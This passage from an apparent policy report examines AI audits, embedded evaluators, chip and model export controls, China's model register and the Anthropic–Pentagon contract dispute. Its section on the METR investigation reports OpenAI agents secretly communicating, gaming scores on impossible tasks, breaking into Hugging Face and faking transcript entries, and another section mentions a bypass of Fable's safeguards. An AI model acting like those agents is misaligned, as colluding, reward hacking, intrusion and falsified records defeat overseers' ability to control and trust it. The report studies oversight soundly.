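| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Records that reveal tampering, physical checks on chips, short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

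The biggest change is between levels 2 and 3. At the lower levels, an auditor can catch mistakes but has to assume the company isn't lying about what it doesn't show. At level 3, the auditor can check this, partly by examining how the company used its computing power. If a developer's chips ran for 10 million hours but the work it declared would take only 9 million, the auditor asks what the chips were doing for the other million.

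The hospital break-in resulted from a mistake. A level 1 auditor would probably have tested the agent's abilities and never looked at the test network. A level 2 auditor would have had a good chance of finding the flaw if the sample had included that network. Levels 3 and 4 are worth their cost mainly when a company or a country has a strong reason to cheat. Brundage and colleagues mention a possible agreement between the United States and China on AI safety, which each side would want to verify.

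They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought level 2 would be possible by the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 perhaps during 2027 if heavy investment began soon. Some of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they know the practical difficulties but would also gain from a larger role for auditors.

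### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses the terms in unusual detail. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Two of its staff and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, which is as much as Brundage and colleagues expect a whole level 1 audit to cost.

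OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for METR to investigate, including which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's systems after 13 July. METR also did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went, or whether the planned fixes would work.

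The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and unedited reasoning. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had worked out how to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat the scoring. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a check of OpenAI's products would have missed most of them.

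At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI later handed over a much larger set. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. Other auditors could detect missing records the same way, by drawing a sample from one source and looking for it in another.

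Three people had six days to review the transcripts, so each would have had to read about 72 a day, and many ran to millions of words or word fragments. They therefore left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. These AI reviewers made mistakes and often accepted the attackers' view of events. METR saw no sign that the reviewers lied but could not rule it out. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the attacking agents had faked, although all the faking that METR found was on a small scale.

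OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without a note in the text, and it reported that OpenAI had not. METR also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected its decisions during drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

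The inquiry is good evidence of what the agents did, but customers and regulators can't learn from it whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR itself thinks a full inquiry should also examine whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

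### Who must let an auditor in

Governments are trying several ways to make such checks routine.

| Scheme | Who checks | What they check | What can follow | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | A private auditor, every year | Safety practices and compliance with the law | A published summary; action by the attorney general | Audits from January 2028 |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors on a state register | Standards still to come | Unregistered auditors may not offer or conduct AI audits | Enacted in 2026 |
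| EU, AI Act | The AI Office or experts it appoints | Compliance and systemic risks | Fines, or restrictions on the model | Powers since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | A private auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Whether a developer follows its framework, and whether the framework is adequate | Among other things, a lenient verifier loses its licence | Bill in Congress |
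| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator the company chooses | Whether the company's controls work | A report to a committee of the board | Voluntary; first deadlines around the end of 2026 |

Illinois requires AI developers to have audits, while California regulates the auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* outlines both approaches; the group campaigned for rules of this kind and advised on the Illinois bill. Illinois also regulates the auditor's access and the publication of results. In California, SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of them. As the group describes them, neither Californian law makes developers hire an auditor. Illinois could therefore have compulsory audits before anyone agrees on how to do them, and developers in California could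 ignore good standards. The two approaches would work better together, for example if Illinois developers used auditors who met California's standards. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how it should license auditors.

The EU relies on a public inspector, the AI Office, which can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators do not depend on the developer to pay or invite them. The Office can also investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientists. The developer may have to provide access to the model and its source code, and refusing access can lead to the same fine as breaking the main rules.

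However, the AI Act largely exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. The AI Office may therefore have had no authority over the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, or over the agent in the hospital example.

The *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would create two checks. Each "large" developer, defined as one that over three years has more than $50m in revenue and spends at least $1bn on AI development, would hire an outside auditor once a year. The auditor would confirm that the developer follows its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily. For developers with more than $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in spending, a licensed verification organisation would also judge whether the framework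 and the company's practices are adequate.

Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore pass while skipping precautions that are worth their cost. The careless developer in the earlier example caused $5bn of expected harm a year and could have halved it by spending $1bn. If its models were worth $6bn a year to society, it would pass without spending the money. A better test would also require any further precaution that is worth its cost, and the Commerce Department could add this requirement when it writes the detailed rules.

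The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model that the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Like Ball's proposal to license private certifying bodies, this rule makes leniency risky for the verifier. It also gives verifiers a reason to report every possible fault, which might lead the developer to overlook a serious one.

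The bill also has a weakness that Ball and Ramakrishnan admitted in their own proposal. Officials could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, so they could not easily extend it to small developers if dangerous models became cheap to build. These terms are from the July 2026 text and may change, since reports in November described a redraft.

The White House accord of 29 September creates no legal duties, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not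 appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. The companies are supposed to develop standards together.

According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would only "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. The accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline, though a company that misses one might face a suit like California's over deceptive promises.

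### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more than an annual audit. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company with about the same access as an employee. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture does not meet.

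METR is a more independent choice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff can see nearly everything that Anthropic's own risk assessors see, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. The exceptions are users' data, legal matters and the design of the models. Anthropic can ask METR to black out information in categories fixed in advance, but it cannot forbid publication. These terms are better than the ones METR had at OpenAI that summer, when OpenAI could remove almost anything not already public.

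On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements do not give them the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to meet the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. It calls them a first phase, so it may give the assessors more access later.

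Anthropic has done most of this with METR, while OpenAI has kept only part of its promise. Both companies can still end the arrangement at any time.

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. A few weeks before signing the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the case may make other employees cautious about talking to evaluators. An agreement with an evaluator could reduce this problem by stating which questions staff may answer.

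### Pay, secrets and a shortage of experts

The experiment in Gujarat showed that auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit neither choose nor pay them. Most of the American schemes let the developer choose and pay its auditor. The FRONTIER Act would at least ban an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and would require licensed verifiers to disclose where their money comes from.

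Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer or what independence requires. Two companies could keep the same promise with very different checks. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main dangers. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and might gain from formal qualifications that small nonprofits lack. Her objection is still good, and Accenture's role at Anthropic illustrates it.

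Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They would also standardise the terms of audits so that developers could not shop around for a lenient one. A separate body, similar to the one that oversees accountants in the United States, would check the auditors. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

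Refusing payment from developers, as METR does, solves only part of the problem. METR still needs developers to give it access voluntarily, and its worry about discouraging them affected how it wrote about OpenAI. It also needs funding from other sources. A law could address both difficulties by requiring developers to give auditors access and pay into a common fund. Annual level 2 audits of ten developers would cost at least $10m a year in total, which is very little for companies of this size.

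Developers worry that auditors will leak their secrets. This is reasonable because details of how a company trains its models are valuable to competitors, and some could help attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Banks and accountants already handle secrets in similar ways.

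Secrecy can also hide embarrassing findings. METR's statement about redactions helps, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important. The FRONTIER Act would make developers justify their redactions. Sending a regulator the full report would be a stronger safeguard, because someone who did not negotiate the redactions could check them.

The shortage of experts is harder to fix. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face and now has roles at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so anything it tends to overlook could go unnoticed at two leading developers. Accreditation might keep out bad auditors, but it could also leave developers waiting for the few good ones. AI assistants can read more than people, though METR's experience with them was mixed.

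Dividing the work would help. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while professional auditors know how to check a company's controls and evidence. Ordinary security firms could test whether a network is sealed or whether a developer keeps its logs, leaving the few people who know how to look for hidden behaviour in a model free to do that.

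## Licences for chips, rented computing power and AI models

Most checks on frontier developers still depend on the developer's consent, but American law requires sellers of advanced AI chips to get a licence before exporting them to China and many other countries. In 2026 the US government extended the same law to cover computing power that foreign data centres rent out and, for eighteen days in June, two of Anthropic's models.

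### How a chip export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences. A company that wants to sell AI chips abroad goes through roughly these steps:

1. It works out whether the chip is powerful enough to need a licence. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H200 has a TPP of about 15,800.
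2. It checks where the chip is going and who owns the buyer. Since 2023, a buyer in a third country has counted as Chinese if its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China.
3. It applies to BIS, naming the buyer, the final user and the purpose. BIS consults other departments, such as Defense and State.
4. Officials judge the application, often starting from a presumption. The rules of October 2023 set a presumption of denial for China and of approval for many other destinations, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).
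5. BIS approves the sale, usually with conditions, refuses it, or returns the application without a decision.
6. After delivery, officials can visit the buyer to see whether the chips are where they should be. In China they need the Chinese government's cooperation to do this.

A presumption of denial does not always lead to refusal. BIS was supposed to presume denial for many sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. Yet Mondaq's *BIS Releases Statistics On Export Licenses To Huawei And SMIC* (2021) reports that BIS approved 69% of the Huawei applications it dealt with and 91% of those for SMIC over about five months in 2020–21. It refused only three applications outright and returned 65.

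Those figures make BIS look more lenient than it probably was. Companies tend to apply when they expect to succeed, and a returned application may be an informal refusal. Most of the approved Huawei licences also covered ordinary goods that would not normally need a licence for export to China.

In December 2025 the US government replaced its old approach to the H200 with a deal that lets Nvidia sell the chip to approved Chinese customers. Under a rule issued the next month, the buyer must have procedures for complying with export law, including checks on its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*, 2026). The laboratory can confirm that a chip is no faster than the licence allows, but control over how the buyer uses it in China depends on the buyer's honesty and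 on visits.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* records a broader objection from some former officials, who say the administration has traded national security decisions for trade concessions or a share of the sales revenue. Giving a licensing office a financial interest in approving sales would create a new kind of regulatory capture, in which the government itself gains from them.

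### Nearly 880,000 chips

Licensing records are normally confidential. In December 2025 two senior Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, used the export control statute to demand information about the planned sales, according to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks (2025). Eleven months later Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used the same statute to make some of the records public.

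Companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, or about a quarter (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). Some of the other chips may have been in applications still awaiting a decision, so the refusal rate is unknown.

The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The Pentagon lists all four as companies linked to the Chinese military. Together they account for just under a third of the approved chips.

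Chris McGuire, a former White House official, doubts that the Commerce Department seriously reviewed the security risks before approving the sales, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Nvidia says the licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes. The published numbers don't include the officials' reasons, so they don't show whether a company on the Pentagon's list received chips for a harmless purpose after a careful review or received them without any review.

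None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. The episode therefore provides evidence of how the office makes decisions, but little about whether the conditions or the visits work.

### Seventeen months to list Megaspeed

BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that cannot receive controlled American goods without a licence. On 23 November 2026 it added Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that had been a major customer of Nvidia, and six related companies. Future licence applications to supply them will face a presumption of denial, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

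American officials began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that in May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia put the company on its own "no-sell" list the following month. The government took another 17 months to impose its trade ban, and other suppliers had no official warning in the meantime.

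*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Commerce agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the Justice Department then took over. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. Officials may have feared that a public listing would alert suspects in a criminal investigation, although Nvidia's refusal to sell had presumably alerted them already.

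The Commerce Department finally added Megaspeed to the Entity List after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. China calls the accusation groundless, and Megaspeed says it obeys the law. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) adds that the department had put nobody on the list since October 2025. The delay over Megaspeed was part of this long pause, so it would be unwise to blame it on one company's lawyers.

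Unlike the South African committee, BIS had many applications and an open investigation. Its weak point was the decision to act on what investigators suspected.

### Renting what one cannot buy

A Chinese company that couldn't buy restricted chips could still rent them. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought large numbers of chips in the mid-2020s, and many served Chinese customers over the internet. On 16 November 2026 BIS posted an interim rule against this, which took effect three days later.

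The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the terms. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China, or from any of about twenty other restricted countries, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers after it has the chips. Data centres already serving them have 90 days to get one. Sales to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion (the four above and Brazil) now need a licence unless the recipient is an American company and the seller files monthly reports.

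The threshold of 12 million TPP is low. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) translates it into 758 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. If these chips trained a model with 16-bit numbers at 40% of their top speed, a plausible rate, they would do about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. They would need more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model in California. Smaller developers and companies that only run models will therefore need licences too.

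The November rule also seems inconsistent with the sales approvals. BIS had approved the sale of 75,000 chips to Alibaba, about 99 times the number of H200s that all the Chinese customers of a foreign data centre combined may now rent without a licence. The two policies don't strictly contradict each other, since a licence is still possible in both cases. They probably differ because different people wrote them. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes BIS's announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule.

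The legal basis for restricting rented computing power is uncertain. BIS had long advised that export law did not cover computing power provided as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over such services, which Congress has not passed. BIS now claims that a 2023 rule already banned some rentals, such as those in which a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it invites violators to report themselves. Companies that relied on the old advice have reason to feel unfairly treated.

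Within days, the rule led the Chinese developer Moonshot AI to cancel a $150m contract to rent Nvidia chips, and Samsung and TSMC to hold back some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, Korea JoongAng Daily reports. Chinese developers may find other sources of computing power, so the cancelled contract is only early evidence of the rule's effect.

### Customer checks and reports of large training runs

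The November rule requires a chip seller to collect evidence of how a data centre screens its customers, including how it checks who owns them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide this evidence, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a violation unless the seller first resolves the doubt. This gives a data centre in Johor a commercial reason to find out who its customers are, even without visits from American officials.

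In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed such checks for a wider purpose. A provider would confirm the identity of anyone who rents a large amount of computing power, and tell the government when a customer appears to be training a very powerful model. At the same 40% of top speed, 10,000 H100 chips would take about 290 days to do 10^26 operations, and a provider is very unlikely to overlook a customer using that many chips for that long.

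A customer might split the work among several providers so that none of them sees a suspicious total. The government could add up the providers' reports if each had to report computing use well below the final threshold. Training across distant data centres is also harder than training in one place. The November rule addresses such splitting by counting "linked data centers" together.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the training reports.

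The November 2026 rule revives the customer checks for data centres abroad, but not the reports on training. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. A Chinese company that needs a licence to rent 1,000 H200s in Malaysia would not need one under this rule to rent them in Virginia. The abandoned rule would have covered the Virginia customer, but would have required only identification and a report, not permission.

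Customer checks do little about dangers from customers whom everybody trusts, such as the developer in the hospital case.

### Licences for models before 2026

In 2023 politicians and AI companies proposed licences for the models themselves. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing scheme, and in the same month Microsoft suggested licences for both the most capable models and the data centres that run them. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley outlined a law under which an independent body would license and audit the developers of advanced models. Congress passed none of these proposals, and President Biden's executive order that October asked developers for reports instead.

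Export law came closer to licensing models. The Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models (those with private weights) to any country, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

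### June to August 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and the announcement changed the administration's approach. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order required officials to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they would choose together with the government.

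The order includes a disclaimer that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot cite the order as authority for such a requirement, but the disclaimer does not stop them from using other laws.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreigner, even an Anthropic employee in California, could access Mythos 5 or its sister model Fable 5. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

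In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter did not describe the danger in detail. The company understood that someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards. It reviewed what it believed was the same technique and found that it exposed a few minor software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic argued that nearly all new releases would stop if every company were held to the standard used to recall Fable, a model used by hundreds of millions of people. This account comes from the company with the most to lose, and outsiders cannot judge how serious the danger was because the government has not published its evidence.

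The letter relied on two powers. One lets the Commerce Department set temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where goods might reach a hostile country's military intelligence service. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, finds both uses new. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said in published opinions since 2009 that using software over the internet is not an export. Nor had it used the second power, which is aimed at Chinese and Russian spies, as the basis for a rule covering all foreigners.

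The government then eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners, which allowed some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew the controls. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

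On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government, and said it was doing so at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. In early August officials reportedly completed the framework that the order had called for, and declined to publish it.

### Requests backed by a threat

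The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The centre, a liberal think tank that often opposes the president, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it objects that after June no developer could treat a government request as optional.

The administration says the framework is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes the June order as stopping short of licensing. The paper even raises the concern that a developer might decline to take part. But the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used wording that suggested licensing when he lifted the export controls. He wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US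 lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

The two companies' cases differ in law. Anthropic needed a licence for two of its products for eighteen days. OpenAI broke no rule by releasing GPT-5.6, and nobody has identified a rule that a wide release would have broken. Calling OpenAI's situation licensing therefore means predicting that the government would have punished it for refusing. That prediction is reasonable, since two weeks earlier OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose its best models overnight, while Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon over its designation as a "supply chain risk". But the prediction is untested, and it would look much weaker if a developer released a covered model without taking part and faced no consequences.

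The distinction between a formal decision and a request matters a good deal to anyone who wants to challenge the outcome, though it may hardly matter to a developer deciding what to do next month. A developer can appeal against a refusal or go to court over an order, but it has nothing to appeal against if it has agreed to a request.

Altman said that he disliked "the government picking the customers", but he did not object to the testing. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that about 100 organisations had early access by August and that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. Early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable for both defence and business, so the choice of partners can favour some companies over their competitors. The firms with most to gain from lobbying here may be customers, whereas capture theory usually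 concerns incumbents shutting out rival suppliers.

The shutdown also hurt businesses that had done nothing wrong but had built products on Fable. They lost access to it without notice, and one of them, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. A narrower instruction, such as one to block requests about software flaws while both sides examined the evidence, might have dealt with most of the danger and done much less harm. To write such an instruction, officials would need to understand a model well before an emergency.

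### China's register

China has registered models since August 2023, when its interim rules on generative AI took effect. A company must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Most chatbots fall into this category. The rules do not apply to research or to systems that a company uses only internally. The American framework has a similar gap, because its review takes place when a developer is about to give a model to outsiders.

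A public technical standard from 2024 sets the criteria. A company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. Many of the 31 risks concern political content, starting with challenges to the socialist system, so a high score is weak evidence about the risk of hacking or loss of control.

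By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 services, 238 of them that year. Another 105 applications that used already registered models had gone through a simpler local procedure. Guha and colleagues doubted that an American agency could manage a licensing scheme for AI. China's numbers suggest that a government can process hundreds of models if it uses only a standard written test. They don't show that the test finds anything important, and companies can train a model to pass if they know what kind of questions to expect.

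The Chinese authorities publish a list of the services they register but not of those they reject. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the rejection rate, as with American chip licences before November 2026.

### Reasons and appeals

| Regime | Are the criteria public? | Does the company learn the reasons? | Can it appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export licences | Yes for the chips and countries; less so for how officials weigh a case | Yes, before a refusal | To a senior Commerce official; seldom to a court |
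| Rented computing power | Mostly | As for chips | As for chips |
| June letter to Anthropic | No | Not in any detail | A customer sued |
| August framework | No | Unknown | The June order creates no rights that a court could enforce |
| China's register | Yes, in a published standard | The public learns only of approvals | In principle, under general administrative law |

Chip sellers have the best procedural protections of the American companies. BIS must tell an applicant why it intends to refuse a licence and allow 20 days for a reply, and the applicant can then appeal within the department. Courts are a weaker safeguard, because Congress exempted export control decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies. A company normally has to argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. The customer who sued over the June letter argued that officials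 had exceeded their powers, but the government lifted the controls so soon afterwards that a court may never need to rule on the claim.

De Mooy thinks the government could review models without publishing secrets. When it controlled encryption exports, it told companies which key lengths needed a licence and kept its code-breaking methods classified. It could similarly announce which hacking abilities trigger a review and keep the test questions secret. She would also set a time limit for each review. After that, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a named legal power and gave written reasons.

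The time limit is a good idea, but 30 days may be too short to find a well-hidden ability. Officials would then have to either allow the model's release or invent grounds for blocking it. Switzerland's 14-day limit works partly because most of the security companies' declarations are routine, whereas few frontier models are. Officials would manage better if the review started earlier, with access to the model while it was still in training.

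Anthropic itself said on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power of this kind, with disclosure and a right to go to court. The FRONTIER Act's provision for emergency orders is one attempt to create such a power. Until Congress passes such a law, a future administration could use the June letter as a precedent against any developer, or drop the reviews altogether, without Congress's approval.

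## Contracts with AI developers

As a customer, a government can also influence a developer by writing its demands into a contract. Dickinson's proposals for security contractors assumed that the customer would want more restraint than the company did. But in the biggest dispute so far over an AI contract, the developer wanted to keep limits that the customer wanted to remove.

### Two limits on Claude

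American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200m. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed.

The department used a version called Claude Gov, under looser rules than those for ordinary customers. The rules allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, or alter or shut down a model already on the department's systems. If the department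 had broken the rules, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also thought that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect people enough.

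Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, called these concerns "understandable" but would not give a supplier a veto over the military. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from its contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

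Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the department up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws.

Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic at most about $100m a year, whereas Anthropic told the court that the wider measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, mostly because defence contractors would have to drop Claude. The department's bargaining power therefore came more from its influence over Anthropic's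 other customers than from what it paid Anthropic.

### One dispute, two judgments

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for it on 27 August. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a sensitive computer system. The government first suggested that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, then dropped the claim. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are obscure. Its remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic, largely because of the company's public criticism.

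Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing. She noted that an official, Emil Michael, called Anthropic a "hostile party" in a memo of 2 March, then emailed Amodei two days later to say they were "very close" to a deal. Her order left the department free to choose another supplier.

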